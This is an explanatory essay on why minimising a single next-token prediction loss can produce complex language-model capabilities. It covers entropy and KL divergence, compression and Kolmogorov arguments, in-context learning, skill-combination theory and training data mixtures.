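# How a single training loss can produce complex capabilities, and what the loss leaves out

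## The puzzle, and what a training loss measures

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it mostly by lowering one number, the training loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the training text. Models that began this way now translate, write software and prove theorems, although none of these tasks appears in the definition of the loss.

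Max Vladymyrov, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, finds this paradoxical. In a short essay, he points out that nobody would sum up a human being with a single number. He jokingly imagines a "universal human performance index" on which Mahatma Gandhi scores 2.764 and Lionel Messi 2.845, scores that leave out what anyone would want to know about either man. Yet the method works for machines. Vladymyrov argues that a simple objective can act as a pressure under which complicated abilities develop, much as natural selection produced complicated organisms. He also concedes that the people who build models judge them by several metrics and adjust the training data to get the results they want. This matters more than he suggests, because it means that the number used to train a model is different from the numbers people use to judge it.

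### Tokens, parameters and the loss

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. The model itself consists of parameters, which are numbers that it uses in its calculations and that training adjusts. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

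Given some text, the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin use the opening "So long and thanks for" and, to keep the arithmetic simple, a vocabulary of four words. Their model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Training doesn't require picking a token because the text already contains the next one. For the same reason, no human needs to label the right answers.

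The loss at one position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.82 if "all" came next and 2.53 if "that" did. Complete confidence in the right token costs nothing, while the cost of a surprise grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these costs over all T predictions:

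L = −(1/T) · Σ log q(next token | all tokens before it)

Here q stands for the model's probability. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, during pre-training the model always receives the true preceding text rather than its own earlier predictions, so a bad prediction at one position doesn't affect the next. In use, the model continues its own output, so an early mistake can affect later predictions.

The cross-entropy loss per token is also called log-perplexity, and its exponential is called perplexity. A model that gave probability 0.25 to every correct token would have a loss of 1.39 using natural logarithms, or 2 bits using base 2, and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, stresses that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction and not success at tasks, though he finds it fascinating how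 well the two still correlate. Measured in bits, the loss is also the average number of bits per token needed to store the text with the model's help, which is why Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, treats pre-training as a form of compression.

### Entropy and excess loss

No model can reduce the loss on ordinary text to zero, because writers can continue the same text in different ways. Suppose a context is followed by token A half of the time, B a quarter of the time and C a quarter of the time, and a model swaps the probabilities of A and B. The losses, in bits, are as follows.

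| Next token | True probability | Cost to a predictor with the true probabilities | Model's probability | Cost to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| B | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Average, weighted by true probability | | 1.5 | | 1.75 |

The 1.5 bits are the entropy of the data, the average cost that remains even for a predictor with perfect knowledge of the probabilities. The model's expected loss is 1.75 bits. The difference of 0.25 bits is the excess loss, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and the model's. The same split holds for any true distribution p and any model q:

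−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log (p/q)

expected loss = entropy + KL divergence

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) describes the entropy as an inherent property of language. Changing the model doesn't change the entropy, so the expected loss can fall only if the KL divergence falls.

The KL divergence cannot fall below zero, and the proof is short. For any positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Put q/p in place of x, multiply by p, and add up over the tokens that can occur:

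Σ p ln (q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0

The left-hand side is the negative of the KL divergence, and it is zero only when q equals p for all of those tokens. The expected loss is therefore lowest exactly when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

To minimize the loss, a model has to give both rare and common continuations the right probabilities, which is harder than picking the most likely token. Suppose a second model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B and C 0.1 each. It ranks the most likely token first, which the model in the table does not, but its expected loss is higher, at 1.82 bits. This is because it is overconfident in A, so its loss is 3.32 bits whenever B or C turns up, which happens half of the time.

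The proof concerns the expected loss, an average over everything the true distribution could produce, but developers can only compute an average over a finite sample. A model could in principle memorise its training text and have a low loss on that text alone, so researchers also measure the loss on held-out data, which they keep out of training. Arora and Goyal note that the two losses are usually close for large language models, because the training text is so large that the model trains on each piece only once or a few times.

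A harder limitation is that nobody can read the excess off the loss. If a model spends two bits on a token, the writer may have had four equally good ways to go on, or the model may have missed something obvious. Arora and Goyal point out that the text alone cannot settle which, and that one would have to ask people how they would have continued. For large bodies of text there is an indirect estimate. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula, a "scaling law", to the losses of models of many sizes, and Arora and Goyal quote it in this form:

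L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. As both grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, and Arora and Goyal take the remaining 1.61 to be the entropy. This assumes that a model would learn the distribution perfectly if its size and training data grew without limit. The constant also depends on the tokenizer and the training method. If they are right, most of the loss is entropy. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.86, of which 0.25 is excess. With ten times as many of each, the loss falls by about 7 per cent, to 1.73, while the excess falls by about half.

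Arora and Goyal use this to explain why a tiny drop in the loss can go with a large change in what a model does. Their example is a test sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Readers can tell that "they" means the councilmen. A model that splits its probability evenly between the councilmen and the demonstrators has one bit of excess loss on that question. Averaged over a passage of a thousand tokens, that bit adds only 0.001 bits per token to the loss, which is easy to overlook on a chart.

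### How one number adjusts billions of parameters

For any one setting of the parameters the loss is a single number. Change the parameters and the number changes, so the loss is a function of all of them together, and training uses the slope of that function. The gradient is the full list of slopes, with one component per parameter, and each component is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

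new value = old value − step size × that parameter's component of the gradient

A model with 405 billion parameters thus gets 405 billion corrections at each step. An algorithm called backpropagation computes them all in one pass, working back from the loss through the network's layers. In practice each step uses a batch of text rather than the whole corpus, so the gradient is an estimate.

The last layer of a language model produces a raw score for each token, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The slope of the expected loss with respect to a token's score is the model's probability for that token minus the true probability. In the table's example, the slopes are −0.25 for A, +0.25 for B and 0 for C, which can't be determined from the loss of 1.75 alone. With these slopes, a step of gradient descent corrects the model by raising A's score, lowering B's and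 leaving C's unchanged.

The gradient resolves part of Vladymyrov's puzzle. Messi couldn't learn how to play better from a score of 2.845, but the gradient of a loss gives a direction for changing every adjustable part of the model. However, gradient descent only follows the local slope, and it isn't guaranteed to reach the lowest possible loss in a large network. The mathematics so far also doesn't explain why a model with a low loss on web text should be able to translate.

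### The stages of training

The stage described so far is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text, mainly web pages with some more carefully chosen material such as books. The result is a base model, which continues text well but has not been specifically trained to follow instructions.

In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically instructions paired with good responses. Jurafsky and Martin note that this stage uses the same cross-entropy loss. With the new data, the model learns to answer questions instead of merely continuing them. Developers then usually train it on pairs of responses to favour the one that people, or another model, preferred.

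Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. A program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The score is called the reward, and for mathematics or code it can come from an automatic check of the answer. Raschka's rule of thumb is that pre-training gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge. Reinforcement learning also typically raises a single number, so it presents the same puzzle, but somebody has to decide what deserves a high reward.

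### Two meanings of "enough"

People who ask whether one number is enough may be asking whether the loss can work as a training signal, so that lowering it produces capabilities. Or they may be asking whether its value summarises what the finished model can do, or should do. Gandhi's 2.764 is absurd as a summary, but that has no bearing on whether a number could serve as a training signal.

The three-token example shows the difference between using the loss to compare models and using it to train them. A model that gives A 0.25, B 0.25 and C 0.5 has an expected loss of 1.75 bits, the same as the model in the table. Suppose that B is a harmless line of code and C is a line with a security hole. The model that overrates B would then be the better choice, but the losses give no reason to prefer it. The loss still works as a training signal for both models, because in each case the gradient points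 towards the true probabilities.

Matching those probabilities would not settle what the model should do, either. In the example, a perfect predictor, sampled in the ordinary way, writes the security hole a quarter of the time because the people who wrote the data did. Jurafsky and Martin give a milder example: a model that repeatedly meets "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors only with male pronouns, and fitting such text better will strengthen the association.

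Averaging also hides differences between kinds of text. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) object that evaluations commonly report a single perplexity for held-out data that mixes many domains. Their benchmark measures a model's fit to each of 546 domains.

Researchers disagree about how a single training loss can produce complex capabilities. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that most other methods harness that intelligence. Others credit the data, arguing that a simple loss is no longer a simple objective when it is computed on complicated text. Sceptics answer that a model can reach a low loss without learning the process that produced the text, and will then fail where the text changes. Some researchers make a bolder claim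 about reinforcement learning, that a single reward can express any goal for an agent. Critics reply that some goals cannot be expressed as one number.

People also disagree about how well the loss summarizes a model. Pachocki proposes that companies use it as a common measure of progress, and he published OpenAI's figures to start the practice. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, welcomes the figures but objects that they cover only pre-training, and that different tokenizers and data sets give different scores. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses a mathematical proof to argue that perplexity can be the wrong measure for choosing between models.

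## The case that predicting well requires understanding

The gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter to lower the loss, but that doesn't explain why lowering the loss should lead to a model that can translate or write software. One explanation is that what people write depends on what they know, want and have seen, so a predictor that captures some of those causes should do better than one that captures only which words tend to follow others. If training keeps lowering the loss, it should eventually favour the predictor that captures the causes.

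Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made this case with the example of a detective novel when Spencer Greenberg (2022) interviewed him for the podcast episode *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* Suppose a model is given the whole novel up to the culprit's name, which the detective reveals on the last page. The model could hardly predict the name well without having picked up a great deal about the plot. With eight equally likely suspects, it would give each a probability of one eighth, and its loss on the name would be 3 bits. If it could narrow the choice to two equally likely suspects, its loss would be 1 bit.

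Sutskever repeated the claim in two interviews in March 2023. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that to predict the next token well, a model has to understand the reality that gave rise to it. When Patel asked whether next-token prediction could only ever match people, Sutskever said he thought it could surpass them, because a good enough predictor could work out what an unusually wise and capable person would do, even if no such person had written any of the training text. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) transcribes the other interview, with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, in which Sutskever said that a network that compresses the correlations in text really well learns "some representation of the process that produced the text".

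He conceded to Greenberg that understanding is a nebulous concept, and said this is why the loss is so useful, since one can measure and improve it. A bigger difficulty is how far the loss has to fall before a model needs to understand the text. The detective novel shows that a nearly perfect predictor would have to follow the plot. But predicting one name correctly, like resolving the pronoun in Winograd's sentence, hardly affects the average loss, and a mediocre model can lower its loss far more by improving its grammar. The more formal arguments differ mainly in how they deal with this gap between perfect prediction and merely better prediction.

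### Prediction as compression

Most arguments that predicting well requires understanding begin with the equivalence of prediction and compression, which *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces to 1948 and 1951 papers by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Arithmetic coding lets a model store a text in about as many bits per token as its loss.

Suppose the tokens A, B and C from the earlier example keep their probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 at every position. A sender wants to transmit the text "A C" to a receiver who has the same predictor. The sender divides the numbers from 0 to 1 in proportion to the probabilities, so that A gets the range from 0 to 0.5, B the range from 0.5 to 0.75, and C the rest. The text starts with A, so the sender keeps A's range and divides it in the same proportions. C's share runs from 0.375 to 0.5. In binary, the numbers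 in that range are exactly those that begin 0.011, so the sender transmits the three bits 011. The receiver sees that this number lies in A's range, writes down A, runs the predictor again with A as the context, and finds C in the same way.

Three bits is also the predictor's total loss on the text, one bit for A and two for C. The flawed model, which swaps the probabilities of A and B, would end with the range from 0.1875 to 0.25. It would need the four bits 0011, and its loss is likewise four bits. In general, the width of the final range is the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to the tokens, and each halving of the width costs another bit:

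bits needed ≈ −log₂(q₁ · q₂ · … · q_T) = sum of the losses = T · L

*Understanding the Behaviors of LLMs*, a set of lecture slides by Jian Li from Tsinghua University, gives a formula for the code length in which rounding adds at most two bits to the whole text. Conversely, a good compressor can be used to build a predictor, because storing a text in n bits in effect gives that text a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. Shannon proved that no code can have an average length below the entropy, so the excess loss is the number of bits per token that a model wastes.

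Language models compress data very well in practice. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) notes that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, compresses text far better than standard tools such as gzip. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) found that models trained mainly on text even beat specialised compressors on other kinds of data. But these comparisons leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a receiver needs the model to read the compressed file. A small file therefore doesn't prove that the model has found a compact description of anything, because the parameters may hold a lot of memorised material.

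### Sutskever's argument of 2023

In August 2023 Sutskever gave a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, and a written version, *Ilya Sutskever: An Observation on Generalization*, sets out his slides and reasoning. He had been thinking about the problem since about 2016. It starts from a contrast with supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with the right answers attached. There, mathematicians have a guarantee. If a learner chooses among F possible functions and trains on n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds for every one of the functions:

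test error − training error ≤ √((log F + log(1/δ)) / n)

With enough examples, a model that does well in training will also do well on new examples from the same source. This doesn't guarantee that a model pre-trained on raw text will do well at the tasks developers care about, such as translation, because pre-training minimizes only the prediction loss. No such guarantee could hold for all data, since a model trained on uniformly random characters would learn nothing useful. An explanation of why pre-training helps with these tasks therefore has to show how they relate to the training text.

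Sutskever makes the connection by asking what happens when a good compressor C handles two datasets, X and Y, together. It should need no more space than it would for each separately:

C(X and Y together) ≤ C(X) + C(Y)

The difference between the two sides is the shared structure of X and Y that the compressor has found. For example, let X be a million random bits and Y the same bits in reverse order. No compressor can noticeably shorten either file alone, so separately they take two million bits. Together they take little more than one million, because a short instruction to reverse X produces Y. Only a compressor that can represent reversal can find this saving. Gzip would miss it because it looks for repeated stretches.

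Now let X be a large body of web text and Y be the data for some task, such as English sentences with French translations. If a fairly simple rule relates the two languages, a strong enough compressor will use it because doing so shortens the compressed file, and whatever the compressor has found in X helps it compress Y.

To say how good a compressor could possibly be, Sutskever turns to Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The complexity K(X) is the length of the shortest program that outputs X. Nobody can beat it by much. Given any compressor C, one can write a program that consists of C's decompression routine followed by the compressed file, and this program outputs X. The shortest program must be at least as short, so

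K(X) ≤ length of C(X) + length of the program for C + a constant

For a large dataset, the program for C is a negligible part of the total. The same reasoning applies to K(Y|X), the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when it can consult X. A competing compressor that also consults X can beat this length by at most the length of its own program. Sutskever calls this low regret, because anyone using a compressor that achieved K(Y|X) would know that nobody else had got much more out of the unlabelled data, even if the data turned out to be useless.

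Conditioning on an entire body of web text is impractical, but a further theorem removes the need for it:

K(X, Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X) + a term that grows only with the logarithm of the data's length

Compressing X and Y together is thus almost as good as compressing X first and then using it as well as possible to compress Y. Ordinary training does something similar, because the sum of a model's losses on both datasets is the length of a joint code, not counting the bits needed to describe the model. Developers can put all their data into one training set without working out which parts help with which tasks.

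The last step is to treat a neural network as a miniature version of Kolmogorov's compressor. A network is a circuit, circuits can carry out small programs, and gradient descent searches over the parameters for a program that fits the data. A larger network can represent larger programs, so it should come closer to the ideal compressor. The results about Kolmogorov complexity are theorems, but this step is an analogy, and most of the disagreement is about whether it holds.

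Sutskever admits that the success of text models has a simpler explanation, since a document with a repeating pattern will probably go on repeating it, so he offered evidence from images. In 2020 OpenAI trained a model called iGPT to predict the next pixel of a picture, without any labels. The researchers then fitted a simple linear classifier to the model's internal activations, to see whether these distinguished the objects in the pictures. Models that predicted pixels better also gave better classifiers, and the work reached 99 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. Sutskever suspects that models learn most from the hardest predictions. To predict a pixel at the start of a new row, a model needs to use much of the picture above it, while a model that fills in gaps can usually rely on the neighbouring pixels. The experiment supports his claim that structure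 learned for one purpose is useful for another, but it doesn't show that the network came close to the shortest program.

### How close a network can come to the ideal

No computer can run Kolmogorov's compressor. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, including those that run for a very long time without finishing. But Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can determine which programs will ever finish.

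Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, reply that an unattainable ideal can still explain why learning works. They start with a function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, which maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0. But 19¹⁶ functions fit the three observations, and equal numbers of them map 0 to each of the 19 possible values. For example, x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with remainders taken after division by 19, fits as well as x does but maps 0 to 9. Past experience cannot justify the usual guess either, because learning which functions to expect is another problem of the same kind. Every learner that beats chance must therefore start with some preference among hypotheses.

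They propose preferring short programs. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, predicts by averaging over all programs, and halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. It is also uncomputable. Critics object that what counts as short depends on the programming language, and that any preference amounts to a preference for short programs in some language. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this, and measure length relative to the information a learner already has, such as the files on its computer. They prove that another algorithm can predict better than this version only to the extent that that algorithm's code contains information about the data.

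That is a good defence of the ideal, but it leaves open whether gradient descent gets near it. Answering questions after his talk, Sutskever said the search procedure was the weakest point of his analogy. Kolmogorov's compressor considers every program afresh, while gradient descent makes small changes to what it already has, so early features persist and the order of the data matters. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example of the problem, using a training objective that counts the length of the model's description as well as its errors. For an algorithmic task, the objective correctly favoured a compact, hand-built solution that generalized well, but standard training from random parameters did not find any such solution. Li adds that some functions are hard to learn from examples even though a very simple program computes them, and that the Transformer,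 the type of network behind most language models, cannot represent certain combinations of functions.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) brings together much of the evidence for the comparison. In 2024 Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several kinds of network on data from a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Transformers predicted these data best, although they did worse on sequences longer than those in training. Genewein and colleagues later attributed that failure to the way the networks encoded position. In 2025 Wan and Mei found that fine-tuning helps more on examples that a model had predicted badly, as one would expect if fine-tuning updated the probabilities the model assigns to different programs. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison. The evidence for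 the comparison is indirect, because a Transformer can outperform other networks on program-generated data without being close to the best possible predictor, and many learning methods would gain more from examples on which they had done badly.

So the theorems explain why there is shared structure for a model to exploit, but experiments are needed to show how much of it training finds. Sutskever himself was saying by November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". Li, who thinks of language models as rough approximations of Solomonoff's predictor, limits the claim in another way. He thinks compression accounts for the intelligence used in drawing conclusions from existing data, but not for the exploration that produces new data.

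### In-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from the text it is processing, while its parameters stay fixed. If a prompt contains three English words, each followed by its French equivalent, and then a fourth English word, the model will usually continue with the French for the fourth, even though it was not trained on that particular list.

Vladymyrov, who compares training to natural selection, sees in-context learning as the crucial adaptation. A language model has to predict differently in a legal contract and in a poem, much as an animal has to behave differently when food is plentiful and when it is scarce. Since the training text contains both, a model that relied on fixed word statistics would predict much of it badly. The loss favours a model that can use the preceding text to work out what kind of text it is predicting.

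A small example makes this exact. Suppose that half of all training texts come from a source that writes A nine times out of ten and B otherwise, and half from a source with the opposite habit. The best possible predictor weighs the two sources by how well each fits the text so far:

| Text so far | Weight on the source that prefers A | Probability that the next token is A |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
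| A | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| A A | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| A A A | 0.999 | 0.90 |

A predictor that ignored the context could do no better than assign a probability of 0.5 every time, for a loss of 1 bit per token. The predictor in the table soon approaches 0.47 bits, the entropy of either source. It has to adapt to the context to reach the lowest loss, although the loss has no term for adaptation.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, state the general result, on which several earlier papers had built. If training draws each text from one of many sources, and source s has a share w_s of the texts, then the predictor with the lowest expected loss gives every text the probability

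Σ w_s · (probability of the text under source s)

This sum is at least w_s times the probability that source s alone gives the text. So on a text from s, the predictor's total loss is at most log₂(1/w_s) bits higher than if it had known the source from the start. In the example, this limit is one bit, however long the text is. For a source that supplies one text in a million, it is about 20 bits. If the sources are all possible programs, with shorter programs given more weight, the result is Solomonoff induction.

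Real models don't reach the lowest loss, and Li and Teng ask how much of the guarantee still holds when a model comes close. Suppose a model's total expected loss on a text is η bits above the minimum. They measure the model's error by summing its squared errors in probability over the whole text. On average across sources, weighted by their training proportions, the excess loss adds at most a constant times η to this sum. But on a single source with share w of the training texts, it can add an error of the order of η/w. For a source that supplies one text in a million, an excess loss of only 0.01 bits allows an additional error of about 10,000.

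To prove that this can happen, Li and Teng alter a good predictor so that it gives A and B equal probability for a long stretch whenever a text begins with a certain very rare opening. The average loss hardly changes, because training texts almost never begin that way, but the predictor is useless to someone whose texts always do. This is a worst case, and the proof doesn't imply that gradient descent produces such models. It does show that a nearly minimal loss guarantees good prediction for common kinds of text but not for rare ones. For intermediate cases, where no source is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, they prove that the error is at most of the order of log C + C·η. This bound gives developers a reason to add examples of tasks that are important but rare on the web.

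### Prequential coding

The guarantees for the best predictor say nothing about how complicated a model has to be to reach it. A model can fit its data by memorising them, and such a model usually does badly on new examples. Statisticians therefore prefer, among the models that fit the data, the simplest one, a principle known as Occam's razor. In terms of code length, the best model minimizes

length of the model's description + length of the data when encoded with the model

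The second length is the sum of the losses. The length of the description is a problem because nobody can compute the shortest description of a network. The comparisons between Chinchilla and gzip left this length out.

Prequential coding avoids the need to transmit the model's weights. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training program. The sender encodes the first batch of data with the untrained network, which takes many bits. Both then train their copies on that batch, the sender encodes the next batch with the updated network, and so on. The total number of bits is the sum of the losses over training, with each batch's loss measured before the network trains on it. By the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network, so the total is a code length for the two together, excluding the training program.

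Suppose a network's loss falls steadily from 10 bits per token to 3 over the first million tokens and stays at 3 for another nine million. The losses add up to 6.5 million bits over the first million tokens and 27 million over the rest, or 33.5 million in all. If the finished network would need 3 bits per token for all ten million tokens, the data account for 30 million bits, which leaves 3.5 million for the model. This figure doesn't depend on the number of parameters. If the loss had taken twice as long to fall, the model's share would have been 7 million bits, so by this measure a model is simple if the network learns it quickly.

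Large language models see most of their training text only once or a few times, so their training curves come close to being codes of this kind. This answers part of the objection about Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes, because the parameters can be enormous without making the code longer, though a receiver would have to repeat the whole training run to decode the text.

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2024) applies the idea within a single context, where the context is a small dataset presented one example at a time. The paper treats the network's fixed parameters as a learning program, and its activations after the first few examples as the model that the program has fitted to them. The loss on each example then measures how well a model fitted to the earlier examples predicts the next one. The sum of the next-token losses over the context is exactly the prequential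 code length of the dataset. Training on these losses therefore favours a network that fits simple and accurate rules to its context, even though the loss contains no term for simplicity. The training data must contain many different datasets, because otherwise the network could store one dataset in its parameters and encode it in almost no bits.

To test this, Elmoznino and colleagues trained networks to predict new examples in artificial tasks. The tasks included fitting straight lines to noisy data, fitting sums of sine waves, and a version of Mastermind in which the network infers an eight-digit code from random guesses and their scores. For comparison, they trained identical networks to give the answer for an example already in the context, which rewards fitting old data but not predicting new data. A narrow bottleneck prevented both kinds of network from looking up the answer. The networks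 trained on new examples predicted them better when contexts were short, especially in harder tasks, but the two kinds did equally well when contexts were long. Given 15 points, the comparison networks fitted complicated polynomials to the noise, while the others found simpler curves closer to the truth. This is good evidence for the theory, because the networks differed only in what the loss trained them to predict.

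The same experiments also show that a good objective isn't sufficient. A small network trained from scratch on each dataset by gradient descent did worse than in-context learning with few examples, but overtook it on Mastermind when examples were plentiful. The in-context learner has to fit a rule in one pass through its layers, while gradient descent can take as long as it needs. Architecture also mattered, and no single type of network was best on every task. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, did worse on Mastermind than a baseline that ignored the guesses and predicted each score by how often it had occurred. The researchers took GPT-4's probabilities for the answer directly, so we can infer little from this test about current models that reason at length before they answer. But the result does illustrate a limit of the theory, which predicts short codes only on average over the training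 tasks, not on a new kind of task.

### Arora and Goyal's theory of skills

Arora and Goyal take the scaling law as given and ask what a fall in the excess loss implies about a model's skills. Their argument doesn't require a perfect predictor or an account of how gradient descent works.

Their theory assumes that text draws on a large set of skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to or knowing that demonstrations can turn violent. Each passage requires k of these skills, picked at random, so the same skills recur in new combinations. One can test whether a model understands a passage by adding multiple-choice questions to it, such as who feared violence in Winograd's sentence about the councilmen. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on passages that require the skill. The crucial assumption is that the model's average loss on these questions closely tracks its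 excess loss on ordinary text.

As the excess loss falls, a smaller share of passages contains mistakes. It might seem to follow at once that the model improves at every skill, but the remaining mistakes could all fall on passages that require the same few skills. Arora and Goyal show that the random mixing limits this. If each passage requires eight skills, a passage that involves one weak skill also involves seven others, and it is hard to find a small set of passages that contains most of the uses of many skills. Let θ be the share of passages with a mistake. They prove that at least a share 1 − α of the skills has an error rate of at most βθ whenever

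H(θ) < k · θ · KL(βα ‖ α)

Here H(θ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability θ, and the last factor is the KL divergence between coins with probabilities βα and α. The proof is a counting argument. The left-hand side measures how many sets of passages of that size exist, and the right-hand side measures how unlikely a given set is to draw so heavily on a fraction α of the skills. When the right-hand side is larger, the expected number of sets that do so is practically zero.

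The same formula covers combinations of skills. Join the passages two at a time. If 5 per cent of the passages contain a mistake, then at most 10 per cent of the joined passages do. Each joined passage requires 16 skills, or eight pairs. The calculation for pairs at 5 per cent is therefore the same as the calculation for single skills at 10 per cent. With k = 8, the formula gives these upper limits on the error rate for at least 80 per cent of the skills, pairs or groups of four:

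| Passages with a mistake | Single skills | Pairs | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 56% | 98% |
| 5% | 16% | 31% | 56% |
| 2.5% | 9% | 16% | 31% |

Under the scaling law, halving the excess loss takes roughly ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data. After one halving, the model is at least as good at pairs of skills as the formula previously guaranteed for single skills. After a second, the same guarantee covers groups of four. These are only the limits on error that Arora and Goyal can prove, so the actual error rates may be much lower. The limits are tighter when passages require more skills, which fits the common belief that difficult, well-written text makes better training data. With two skills per passage and mistakes in 10 per cent of passages, the method gives no guarantee.

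This matters for the objection that language models only repeat their training text. Arora and Goyal imagine 10,000 skills and a model that has become good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. After three tenfold increases, to 10 trillion tokens, the guarantee extends to groups of eight skills. There are about 10³² such groups, so even if every token began a passage with a new combination, the training text could contain only a tiny fraction of them. A model competent at most of these groups must have learned to combine skills that never appeared together in its training text.

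The weakest point is the assumption about the test questions, because it builds in much of what the theory is supposed to explain. It says that a lower excess loss on text goes with better answers to questions about that text. This already connects prediction to comprehension, and the mathematics only shows how the improvement spreads over skills and their combinations. Arora and Goyal prove that some questions with this property exist, but the ones in their proof are artificial, such as whether the next word belongs to a particular list. The excess loss could also fall because a model has learned the typical phrasing of some website, which wouldn't help it answer any question a person would ask. Real text also doesn't mix skills evenly. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters, such as news and mathematics, but then they can't predict how fast the loss will fall in each. Their guarantees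 also hold only for text like the training text.

The prediction about combinations is easier to test than the assumption. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, picked random sets of skills from a list and asked chatbots to write a short text that used all of them. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills at a time. They estimate that it is unlikely to have seen so many of these combinations in training, which suggests that it was combining the skills itself. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) followed simple and composite skills during pre-training and found that composite skills reliably appeared after their component skills. This order fits Arora and Goyal's theory, but most other accounts of learning would predict it too.

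## The case that the data supply the complexity

Arora and Goyal assume that text draws on thousands of skills. If it does, Vladymyrov's puzzle may rest on a mistake, because the pre-training objective was never simple. The formula for the cross-entropy loss fits on one line, but developers have to apply it to text to compute a loss. They apply it to trillions of tokens, and predicting each token is a separate problem.

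Some of these questions are hard. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, give the example of the text "2534 + 7261 =". A model could memorise the answers to short sums, but there are far too many long ones, so at some point it has to learn to add. The training loss averages the model's results over trillions of questions, and reducing them to one number doesn't make the task simple.

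Ockham's razor is the principle that scientists should prefer simple models. Krakauer (2023), in *Unifying complexity science and machine learning*, points out that neither a genome nor a large neural network is simple, but the processes that produce them, natural selection and machine learning, take only a few lines to describe. Krakauer calls this "Meta-Ockham" and adds that such a process needs a history to draw on and a memory to store it in. In a language model, the training text would be the history and the parameters the memory.

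### The data mixture

Developers take the training text from several sources, such as web pages, books and code, so the loss is a weighted average:

L = w₁ · L₁ + w₂ · L₂ + …

L₁ is the average loss on text from the first source, and w₁ is that source's share of the training tokens. Changing these shares changes which model has the lowest loss, although the formula for the loss on each token stays the same.

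In an earlier example, a line of code with a security hole, C, followed a certain context 25 per cent of the time. Suppose the developers replace half of that text with carefully reviewed code, in which C follows the context only 1 per cent of the time. If nothing in the context shows which kind of code it is, the ideal prediction for C falls to 13 per cent. If the context does show it, the ideal prediction is 25 per cent for the original code and 1 per cent for the reviewed code, whatever the mixture. The mixture still affects a real model, because its parameters and training time are limited and the gradient mostly improves its predictions on common text. Developers who choose a mixture are therefore choosing goals for the model, even if they think of it as cleaning up a dataset.

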